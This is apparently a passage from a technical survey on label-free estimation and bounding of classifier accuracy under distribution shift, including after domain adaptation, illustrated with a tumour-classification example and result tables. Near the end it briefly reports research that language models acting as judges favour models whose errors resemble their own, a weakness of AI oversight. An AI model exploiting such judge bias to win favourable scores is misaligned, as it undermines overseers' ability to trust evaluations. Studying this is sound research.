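Optimal-transport estimates use assumed class frequencies directly. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) assume that each class is as common in the target as in the source. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), assigns labels in those proportions to the target predictions, one per prediction. The mismatch for each prediction is one minus the probability that the model gave the assigned label. COT finds the assignment with the smallest total mismatch and uses the average mismatch as the estimated error.

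Suppose a classifier calls eight of ten patches tumour and two normal, each with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. If half the source patches are tumour, COT assigns five tumour labels and five normal ones, so three of the patches called tumour must take normal labels. Each of those three adds 0.9 to the total and each of the other seven adds 0.1, which gives an estimated error of (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) / 10 = 34%.

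The 34% figure makes sense if the classes are balanced, because at least three of the eight tumour predictions must then be wrong. But if eight of the patches are tumour, the classifier could be right about all of them, in which case 34% is far too high.

Average confidence corresponds to assigning every prediction its own predicted class as the label, which always has the lowest transport cost. COT therefore never estimates a lower error than average confidence does. Lu and colleagues also tested COTT, a version that sets a cost threshold so that the share of source examples above it matches the source error rate. The share of target examples above the threshold is then the estimated target error. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points, again with the negative-entropy version of ATC.

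| Shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, artificial corruptions | 10.83 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17 | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

The threshold version had the lowest error of the four on unseen subpopulations and on Camelyon17. On Nonliving-26, ATC sometimes estimated an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%, and the transport methods avoided such extreme failures. But the threshold version overestimated the error on the online comments, an overestimate that Lu and colleagues attribute to a change in class frequencies.

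In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same calculation to radar detectors, which decide whether an echo comes from a target, such as a ship, or from background clutter. They found that average confidence estimated accuracy less well as the detector's predicted class frequencies moved away from the true ones. On measured radar data, both the basic transport estimate and a thresholded version consistently beat the other label-free methods they tried. The researchers assume that the clutter changes but the proportion of target echoes stays about the same. In a busier shipping lane, a detector that correctly reported more ships could therefore appear to be making more errors.

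### What adaptation does to confidence

Zang and colleagues recommend estimating a detector's performance first and adapting it only if the estimate has fallen substantially. That order suits these methods because the tests above used models that had not been adapted to the target. A check on whether adaptation worked has to come afterwards, and by then entropy minimisation or pseudo-labelling may have raised the model's confidence in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

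In the ATC example, 270 of 1,000 target patches were below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy was 73%. Suppose adaptation raises the model's confidence on 220 of these patches above the threshold without changing any predicted class. Only 5% of patches now fall below it, so the estimate rises to 95%. The classifier's actual accuracy has not changed, but a hospital comparing the two estimates would think accuracy had risen by 22 points.

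Comparing the model's predictions before and after adaptation is a simple way to catch this case, because accuracy cannot change by more than the share of predictions that change. If adaptation altered the predicted class on only 4% of patches, accuracy rose or fell by at most four percentage points, regardless of how the model's confidence changed. When many predictions have changed, this limit is too loose to be of much use.

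Measures of spread can fail in the same way. Deng and colleagues took the nuclear norm from research on domain adaptation, where maximising it is a training method. A model trained this way will score well even if its predictions are wrong. The transport estimate offers little extra protection. If the predicted class frequencies match those of the source, no prediction has to take a different label, and the estimate is the same as average confidence. If training has also made the model nearly certain of everything, the estimated error is close to zero.

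### Recomputing the threshold

The 95% estimate used a threshold from the unadapted model. One fix is to run the adapted model on the held-out source patches and choose a new threshold. ATC depends only on the order of the confidences, so if adaptation has sharpened source and target predictions in the same way, the new threshold removes the effect of the sharpening. The threshold might rise from 0.80 to 0.97, and about 27% of target patches would again fall below it.

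But entropy minimisation usually trains on the target patches alone. If it makes the model much more confident on them and hardly changes its confidence on the source, the threshold barely moves and the estimate stays near 95%.

Feature alignment causes a different problem. If source and target features have identical distributions, the model's confidences do too. The share of target patches below the new threshold then equals the source error, so ATC always returns the source accuracy, as does difference of confidences. In the earlier construction where alignment swapped the classes, both would give 100% accuracy for a classifier that gets every target example wrong.

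Real alignment is never perfect, so the repair has to be tested in practice. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, tested it on DANN and on two methods that also use the entropy of the predictions during training, DANN+E and CDAN+E. They computed ATC's threshold from the adapted model's own source confidences. They also tried Deng and Zheng's line based on the Fréchet distance, fitted to 50 altered copies of the source set, and the projection norm. The projection norm trains a new model on the adapted model's pseudo-labels and measures how far its parameters move. The average errors on four image benchmarks, in percentage points, were as follows.

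| Estimate | Office-Home | Office-31 | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 5.05 | 3.37 | 3.48 | 4.25 |
| Fréchet-distance line | 3.31 | 2.81 | 4.96 | 3.10 |
| Projection norm | 6.26 | 4.85 | 6.30 | 5.91 |

These errors are much smaller than the worst cases would suggest, and much smaller than the models' calibration errors. On Office-Home, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 24 points for DANN and 31 for CDAN+E, but ATC's estimates were off by only about five. The Fréchet-distance line had smaller errors than ATC on three of the four benchmarks, even though these adaptation methods train source and target features to look alike. Fitting the line separately to each adapted model may explain why it still worked.

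An estimate that is off by three to five points can rule out a model far below the required accuracy, but it can't confirm a small gain over the source-only model. The averages cover several tasks and methods, so the error on some models could be larger. All three methods were based on domain-adversarial training, and the results may not carry over to Tent or to training on pseudo-labels, which affect confidence more directly. Research on error bounds has also compared confidence estimates on domain-adversarial models.

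The calibration results suggest that using entropy in training raises confidence too much. DANN+E had a larger calibration error than DANN on Office-Home (30.0 points against 24.0), Office-31 (14.1 against 12.6) and DomainNet (18.8 against 13.6), but a slightly smaller one on VisDA. For CDAN+E on Office-Home, the best temperature averaged 1.87 on the source and 2.86 on the target, so the models were more overconfident on the target. Networks are often overconfident after a shift even without adaptation, which may explain part of the difference.

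### Calibrating with an estimated accuracy

If confidence is too high after adaptation, the hospital might try to recalibrate it for the target. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) reports that existing calibration methods for adapted models often fail, particularly when the domains are very different. Most of these methods rely on source labels. On one Office-Home task, Penso and Goldberger found that the adapted model was about equally accurate on source images that resembled the target and on those that didn't. Giving more weight to the images that resembled the target therefore could not reveal the model's lower accuracy on the target.

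Their own method first estimates the target accuracy, for instance with ATC or the Fréchet-distance line. It then groups the source examples by confidence, measures each group's accuracy, and multiplies it by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy. Finally, it chooses the temperature that brings the target confidences closest to these scaled accuracies. For CDAN+E on Office-Home, this reduced the calibration error from 31.3 points to 7.9, compared with 16.7 for temperature scaling on the source and 5.2 for scaling with the true target labels.

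The result is useful if the hospital needs more realistic confidences, but it can't be used to check accuracy. Suppose the source accuracy is 90% and the estimated target accuracy is 73%. The method scales each group's accuracy by 0.81 and adjusts the confidences until they average about 73%. If the true accuracy were 60%, they would still average about 73%, because the average only repeats the original estimate and isn't separate evidence for it.

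## What does agreement among several models say about their accuracy?

Other classifiers can provide evidence that the model's own confidence cannot. If several classifiers label the same target patches, the hospital can count how often they agree, even without true labels. Under strict conditions, those counts determine each classifier's accuracy.

### Three classifiers with independent errors

Labels and predictions are +1 for tumour and −1 for normal. Suppose that half the patches are tumour, each classifier is equally accurate on both classes, and the classifiers' errors are independent given the label. For a classifier with accuracy a, the average product of prediction and label is c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

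The product of two classifiers' predictions is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. With balanced classes and symmetric errors, this average is also the correlation between the predictions. If the classifiers' errors are independent, it equals the product of their c values.

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of patches, 1 and 3 on 71%, and 2 and 3 on 78%. Then

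c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.42, c₂c₃ = 0.56.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.36, so c₁ is 0.6 and classifier 1 is 80% accurate. The other two values are 0.8 and 0.7, so the other two classifiers are 90% and 85% accurate.

The equations also hold if all three signs are reversed, with accuracies of 20%, 10% and 15%. Only the assumption that each classifier beats chance rules this out. Solving for the accuracies requires at least three classifiers, because two that agree on 74% of patches could be 80% and 90% accurate, or 74% and 100%.

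The independence assumption is the weak point. Suppose a staining artefact at the new hospital makes all three classifiers wrong on the same 10% of patches, and nothing changes on the rest. The three agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 73.9% and 80.2%, because the classifiers always agree on the patches they all get wrong. The same calculation then gives these results:

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
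|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 76.5% | 86.8% |

The artefact lowers every classifier's accuracy by at least eight points but raises every accuracy estimate. Adding a fourth classifier can sometimes reveal this, because independence requires r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between classifiers 1 and 2, and so on. This check fails if all four classifiers are equally accurate, because the equation then holds despite the artefact.

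Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, removed the need for balanced classes and symmetric errors. They assume that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the label, and that the loss is a sum of one term per view plus a term that doesn't involve the label. The log loss has this form for a model that uses a separate network for each view and adds the three outputs before the softmax.

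For each view v, they define a matrix M_v whose entry (i, j) records how strongly that view favours class i, on average, when the true class is j. For plain right-or-wrong scoring, this is the confusion matrix. If π holds the class frequencies and h_v the view's scores for each class, independence gives

E[h_v] = M_v π and E[h_v h_wᵀ] = M_v diag(π) M_wᵀ,

for any two different views v and w, along with a similar equation for all three views at once. Unlabelled data supply the left-hand sides. Solving the equations gives the matrices and the class frequencies, and from these the expected loss. The target need not resemble the source at all, and the number of examples required doesn't depend on the size of the model.

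The solution does not identify which class is which. If the new hospital had swapped the meanings of "tumour" and "normal", the unlabelled data would be identical. Steinhardt and Liang therefore report the lowest loss over all ways of naming the classes. This is correct only if the model is matched to the right labels on average. For the earlier alignment that swapped the classes, this rule would give the wrong names and a low loss. They also note that two views are not enough for an exact answer, and that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the views become less informative about the label.

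Steinhardt and Liang tested their method on handwritten digits, using three views that were independent given the label. To make the views, they drew three images of the same digit at random and took every third pixel from each. They then darkened the test images progressively towards the edges, and their estimates stayed close to the true loss. Three regions of one tissue patch share a stain, a scanner and a patient, so models' errors on them are unlikely to be independent given the label. The method can allow for hidden subclasses that link the views, such as different ways of writing a 4, if the views can distinguish them. Steinhardt and Liang left open whether it can work with partly dependent views in general.

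### Two training runs of one network

Networks trained on the same labelled slides will share many errors, but agreement can still be informative if the amount of sharing is predictable. For any classifier A and comparison classifier B,

disagreement − error of A = (share where A is right and B is wrong) − (share where both give the same wrong answer).

If two tumour classifiers each get 20% of patches wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of patches and they disagree on 32%. If both are wrong on 16%, they disagree on only 8%. Their disagreement rate equals their 20% error rate when each classifier shares exactly half of its errors with the other.

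Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that on data like their training data, two neural networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and compared their predictions on unlabelled test images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, pairs with different training images and different starting weights had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images. When only the starting weights differed, the error was 33.7% and the disagreement 30.7%.

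Their explanation is that a large collection of such networks is calibrated as a whole. This means that, among the patches that a share q of the networks call tumour, a share q really are tumour. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such a patch with probability 2q(1 − q). A randomly chosen network misses a tumour with probability 1 − q and wrongly flags a normal patch with probability q, so its average error on these patches is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.9, both are 18%. Averaged over all values of q, the total disagreement therefore equals the total error.

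The proof allows the test data to come from a different distribution, as long as the collection of models is calibrated on that data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except in transfers from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. They acknowledge that anyone who doesn't already know whether the collection is calibrated would need labels to check, which defeats the purpose of the method.

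Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason. They show that the expected disagreement is the error rate that the collection's averaged predictions imply. The estimate therefore resembles average confidence and depends on calibration in the same way. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both test sets it worsened as Kirsch and Gal included images on which the networks disagreed more.

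However, in their results, test error also rose almost linearly with disagreement, even where calibration was poor. Calibration does not explain this relationship, so disagreement may be more useful in practice than the theory justifies.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A steadier relationship appears when many models are compared on both domains. *Accuracy on the Line* reported that, on many benchmarks, plotting models' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives points close to a straight line. With the line's slope and intercept, one could estimate any model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but finding them directly takes target labels.

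*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang et al., 2022) adds a second plot with one point for each pair of models, showing how often the pair agreed on the source and on the target. Where the accuracies formed a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. On satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 and 0.954. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the agreement line can be used in place of the accuracy line.

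Both plots use the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve and makes the points straighter. The fitted relationship is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where a and b come from the agreement rates. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of source patches and 80% of target patches, and another pair on 80% and 68%. After the transform, these points are (1.28, 0.84) and (0.84, 0.47), which give a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.25. A model with 95% source accuracy then has an estimated target accuracy of 87.5%. In practice, the fit would use many pairs.

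This simple version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often the model being assessed agrees with each of the others on the target, and needs at least three models. Baek and colleagues tested both on collections of at least 50 networks. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, with ATC for comparison.

| Shift | R² of agreement line | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
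|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| ImageNetV2, a re-collected test set | 0.993 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | 0.995 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

The method fails on Camelyon17, where models with similar source accuracy have very different target accuracies. Their agreement rates are just as scattered, so a hospital could see from unlabelled data that it should not trust the method's estimates. Few other estimates come with such a warning. But the warning relies on an unproven pattern across benchmarks, and a straight agreement line doesn't guarantee a matching accuracy line. With random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, for instance, the agreement rates often formed a line with a different slope or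 intercept from the accuracy line.

A hospital that trains only one network can save copies of it during training and compare them. Lines fitted to such copies gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

For an adapted model, the choice of comparison models matters more. Successful adaptation raises target accuracy without necessarily raising source accuracy, so it should move a model above the line that source-only models form. Suppose an adapted classifier has 95% source accuracy. On the line above, ALine-S estimates 87.5% whether its target accuracy is now 92% or 70%. ALine-D would respond to the adaptation, but possibly in the wrong direction. If the adapted model corrects errors that all the source-only models share, it agrees with them less often and its estimate falls. The hospital would do better to compare several adapted models with one another, though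 they may share whatever errors the adaptation introduced. (Tests of the line after test-time adaptation belong with the monitoring of deployed models.)

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Hospitals now often start from a large pretrained network and train it briefly on their own task. Copies of the same network that change only a little are likely to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: different random starting weights for the final layer, a different order of training examples, and a different random tenth of the training data.

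Only the random starting weights reliably produced an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two, the models agreed nearly as often on the target as on the source, which made the loss of accuracy look too small. The table shows the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 66 for a true score of 60 has a 10% error. The image results use a classifier on top of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and the text results use the language models GPT-2 and OPT.

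| What differed between copies | Corrupted photographs | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

This contrasts with the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained from scratch, where the source of randomness made little difference.

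Mixing different pretrained models also worked for text. Eleven language models fine-tuned from the OPT, GPT and Llama families all fell on the same accuracy line, with a matching agreement line. On questions about Reddit posts, ALine-D was off by 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for ATC and 26.6% for treating the agreement rate as the score. ATC was better on ImageNetV2, where it was off by 3.0% and ALine-D by 8.4%.

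These averages exclude shifts with an R² of 0.95 or less, which again include Camelyon17. The approach also failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and the study did not test long written answers. Its largest language models had seven billion parameters and dated from 2023, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

### Stand-ins for the missing labels

The hospital could build one good reference model instead of comparing many similar ones, and treat its predictions as the labels. The classifier's estimated error is then the share of patches on which it disagrees with the reference. This estimate can't be off by more than the reference's error rate. If they disagree on 20% of patches and the reference gets 5% wrong, the classifier's true error is between 15% and 25%. But the hospital doesn't know the reference's target error either.

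Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, use domain-adversarial training to obtain a reference model. They then maximise its disagreement with the classifier while requiring it to still do well on the source and keep the features of the two domains matched. They call the resulting disagreement the proxy risk. Maximising it makes the estimate more conservative, and researchers have since developed this idea into error bounds.

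*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* uses several references and improves them in rounds:

1. Train an ensemble, usually of five networks.
2. Flag every target example on which the ensemble's majority vote differs from the classifier's prediction.
3. Use the majority vote as a pseudo-label for the flagged examples, and train the ensemble further on the source data plus these examples, with a small weight.
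4. Repeat for five rounds. The share of examples left unflagged is the estimated accuracy.

The references need to be right where the classifier is right and to keep disagreeing with it on the examples already flagged. On the classifier's remaining errors, they need to either be right or give wrong answers that differ from one another. These can still expose an error, because few of them will match the classifier's answer.

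The researchers built ensembles either from random starting weights or from successive copies of a network saved during domain-adversarial training. They tested 59 shifts. For ordinary source-trained networks, the average errors in percentage points were as follows.

| Data | Average confidence | Proxy risk | Ensemble, random starts | Ensemble, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
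| Office-31 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife cameras | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Matching the features helped on four of the five groups. On the wildlife cameras, where class frequencies differ between source and target, the ensemble trained from random starts did better, as we would expect from the earlier bounds on alignment. A hospital therefore has to know something about the shift to choose the right kind of reference.

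Both of these approaches need the labelled source data, but the method in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2023) does not. It adapts a copy of the classifier to the unlabelled target images and uses this copy as the reference. Before the copy labels an image, the method alters the image slightly in the direction that most changes the copy's prediction. Images near a class boundary often switch class, so the comparison counts more of the doubtful cases as errors. The size of the alteration depends on factors such as how uncertain the copy is about each image and how much the copy differs from the original classifier.

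They re-implemented the other methods and compared them on 63 shifts. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Data | Two training runs | Proxy risk | Ensemble, random starts | Ensemble, matched features | Adapted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 27.8 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 2.2 |
| Office-31 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Office-Home | 37.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| VisDA | 29.3 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
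| CIFAR-10 and corruptions | 3.0 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 and corruptions | 6.3 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| All 63 shifts | 14.0 | 14.3 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Disagreement between two training runs estimated accuracy well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but very badly on Office-Home, where the domains include clip art and product photographs. The ensemble with matched features was off by 11.3 points on digits here but by 2.3 in the original experiments, which used a different mix of digit collections and different networks. So these averages are a poor guide to how far off an estimate will be on any particular new shift.

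A more basic limitation of the adapted copy is that Lee and colleagues use it to estimate the accuracy of the *original* classifier, assuming that the adapted one is better, which is what a hospital checking its adaptation wants to find out. The share of changed predictions limits how far accuracy can have moved, but it doesn't show the direction. If the two classifiers disagree on 30% of patches, adaptation could have raised or lowered accuracy by as much as 30 points.

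In their own adaptation results, the original classifier, trained on handwritten digits, got 47.8% of photographed house numbers right. One source-free adaptation method raised this to 83.5%, but another cut it to 11.0%, so the second adapted model would have been a very poor reference.

### Borrowing a foundation model

A foundation model that was not trained on the source labels is less likely to repeat the classifier's errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with the classifier under test in a method called FRAP.

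CLIP scores each target image against the class names. Its raw scores give nearly equal probabilities to every class, so FRAP applies temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities closest to the classifier's over the whole target set. FRAP then averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.

Suppose the classifier gives a patch a 90% probability of being tumour and CLIP gives it 30%. Their confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, so the classifier gets 56% of the weight and the combined probability of tumour is 64%. FRAP scores the patch by multiplying the classifier's probability for each class by the combined probability for that class and adding the results, which gives 0.61. If CLIP had given tumour 70%, the score would have been 0.75. As in ATC, patches that score below a threshold set on held-out source data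 count as errors.

Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 groups of shifts. The average errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| Thresholded optimal transport (COTT) | 6.72 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, a similar image–text model | 7.32 |
| FRAP with random predictions in place of CLIP | 8.10 |
| ATC, using maximum confidence | 8.45 |
| CLIP's predictions used directly as labels | 10.32 |
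| Disagreement between training runs | 14.87 |

FRAP's lead over optimal transport is small, and FRAP had the lowest error on only 6 of the 18 groups. It did best on new variants of CIFAR-10, with an error of 2.1 points. It did badly on handwritten digits, with an error of 12.4 points compared with 2.0 for average confidence.

Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised FRAP's average error by only 1.6 points, and FRAP still did slightly better than ATC. Most of its accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own confidence and the source threshold, while the outside model contributes modestly. Li and colleagues reasonably present this result as evidence of robustness, but it also means that a good estimate from FRAP is weak evidence that the outside model was good.

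FRAP's reference is also an average that includes the classifier's own predictions, and FRAP uses a temperature to make CLIP's confidence resemble the classifier's. If entropy minimisation has made an adapted classifier too confident, the classifier gets more weight in the average. The tests used source-trained classifiers, so they don't show how large this effect is.

### How independent is the reference?

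The earlier identity shows that a reference makes the estimated error too high when it is wrong on patches that the classifier gets right, and too low when both give the same wrong answer. A more accurate reference makes fewer mistakes of the first kind, but may make nearly as many of the second if its remaining errors are the ones it shares with the classifier.

References trained on the same slides can learn the same shortcut. If stain colour predicted tumour at the three source hospitals, every network trained there may rely on it. References adapted with the same method as the classifier can also fail in the same way. In the example where alignment swapped the classes, a second network aligned the same way would agree with the first on every patch, so the estimated error would be 0% when the true error was 100%.

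Outside models are not trained on the source labels, but they may still share the adapted model's weaknesses. All ten pathology foundation models that de Jong and colleagues examined strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. If the hospital's classifier and its reference model both build on such models, a new scanner could cause errors in both at once.

Measurements on language models suggest that using different developers and architectures does not ensure independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Sharing a developer or architecture increased the overlap, but larger and more accurate models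 had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

Comparing the answers of two such models would miss 60% of the questions that both get wrong. A stronger reference model would make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may match those of the model under test. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so a high score may partly reflect similarity.

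To measure how often the adapted classifier and the reference make the same error, the hospital could hide one source hospital's labels, as with the fitted distance lines, and build both models as if that hospital were the real target. It could then check both models' answers against the labels. If they gave the same wrong answer on 10% of patches, and only the reference was wrong on another 4%, the disagreement rate would understate the classifier's error by six percentage points. Repeating this for each source hospital would show how much the gap varies, although a stain unlike any of the three could still produce a larger gap.

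## Can target error be bounded instead of estimated?

Even a good accuracy estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and for a hospital an overestimate is more dangerous. If a classifier is 88% accurate but the estimate is 80%, a useful tool goes unused until someone labels some slides. If it is 70% accurate but the estimate is 88%, the hospital uses it and it misses tumours. The hospital may therefore prefer an upper bound that the true error should rarely exceed, even if the bound is usually well above the true error.

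A bound is most useful for deciding whether accuracy meets a required level. If the target error is at most 12%, the classifier meets an 85% accuracy requirement. If it is at most 40%, the hospital has learned little, because the true error might be 5%. Upper bounds also can't show that adaptation helped, because the bound could fall from 40% to 20% while the true error rose from 5% to 15%.

### Why the older bounds rarely help

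The Ben-David bound includes a joint error that nobody can measure without target labels. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 bounds in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* and found that 22 contain a term that requires target labels, even assuming covariate shift and a source that covers the target. None of the 25 original papers reported a value for its complete bound.

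Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds under favourable conditions. One task mixed plain handwritten digits with digits blended into photographs, and the other mixed two collections of chest X-rays. They built both tasks to satisfy covariate shift and overlap, and assumed the importance weights were known exactly. All four bounds on the error still exceeded 100%, so they gave no information about it.

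Much of the excess came from a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the distance between the network's weights before and after training. The importance-weighted bound multiplies this penalty by the largest importance weight, which was about 11 in both tasks, so a penalty of 5 points would become 55. To shrink the penalty, the researchers trained a network briefly on part of the data, used it as the starting point, and evaluated the bound on the rest. Some of the bounds then became informative, and the importance-weighted one was the tightest that needed no target labels. But it applies to a random network drawn from around the trained one, and like any reweighting it needs a source that covers the target.

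Recent theory removes some terms from these bounds, but the bounds still require an assumption. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a classifier that disagrees with each candidate f on the target no more often than f is wrong on the source, up to a small margin. The classifier's target error is then at most the joint error of the best candidate plus that margin. This bound has no term for the distance between the domains, but the joint error still depends on target labels.

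### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a tighter bound by considering only the classifier the user wants to check. Their method, DIS², uses the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers:

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement rate on the target − disagreement rate on the source.

Suppose that a single function y* gives the correct label for every input in both domains. Disagreeing with y* is the same as being wrong, so

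target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*).

This equation is exact, but its last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic h′ to agree with h on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. They assume that the critic's discrepancy with h is at least as large as that of the true labels, Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′). This is plausible because the critic, unlike the true labels, is chosen to contradict h on the target.

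With n_S held-out source examples and n_T held-out target examples, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ under this assumption:

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)).

The first two terms on the right are measured on the held-out examples, and the last allows for sampling noise. Suppose a classifier has a source error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source patches and 30% of target patches. The discrepancy is 28 points, so the first two terms add up to 33%. With 5,000 examples from each domain and a 1% failure probability, the sampling term adds 4.8 points. The bound on target error is then 37.8%, which means target accuracy is at least 62.2%.

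More unlabelled slides would not tighten the bound much. Ten times as many target patches would reduce the sampling term to 4.3 points, while ten times as many labelled source patches would reduce it to 2.5. Source noise matters more because a source patch can raise or lower the total, whereas a target patch can only raise it.

The earlier circle example, with the source and target in adjacent quarters, shows what the method gains by keeping h fixed. Here all the source labels are the same, and h is the best guess, a line through the middle of the target quarter. Two other lines, one at each end of that quarter, agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target, so the Ben-David bound is at least 100% for every classifier. But no critic can have a discrepancy of more than 50 points with h, so apart from sampling noise, DIS² gives a bound of 50%, the largest error h could have.

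An unrestricted critic could learn to recognise target images and disagree with the classifier on all of them, so the bound would be close to 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict the critic to a linear layer on top of the classifier's features or its raw class scores. Using class scores restricts the critic more, which makes the bound tighter but the assumption riskier. A badly trained critic makes the bound too low, so they train several critics and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

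### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image datasets, including Camelyon17, with a failure probability of 1%. They trained some models on the source alone and adapted others with FixMatch, BN-Adapt, DANN or CDAN. The table separates the domain-adversarial methods, DANN and CDAN, from the rest. Coverage is the share of cases where the true error was no higher than the predicted error. Mean absolute errors are in percentage points.

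| Method | Coverage, other models | Coverage, domain-adversarial | Mean absolute error, other models | Mean absolute error, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 2% | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 2% | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Thresholded confidence (ATC) | 30% | 18% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Optimal transport (COT) | 26% | 18% | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| DIS², class scores | 99% | 75% | 15.0 | 9.4 |
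| DIS², full features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| DIS², class scores, no sampling term | 76% | 42% | 8.3 | 6.4 |

An estimate that was too high as often as too low would have a coverage of about 50%. The four confidence-based estimates had lower coverage, so they were usually too high, and they tended to overestimate accuracy most when the true accuracy was low. The DIS² bound with class scores almost always held for models trained without domain-adversarial methods. That group includes models adapted with FixMatch and BN-Adapt, and the bound failed so rarely across the group that it can't have failed often for either method.

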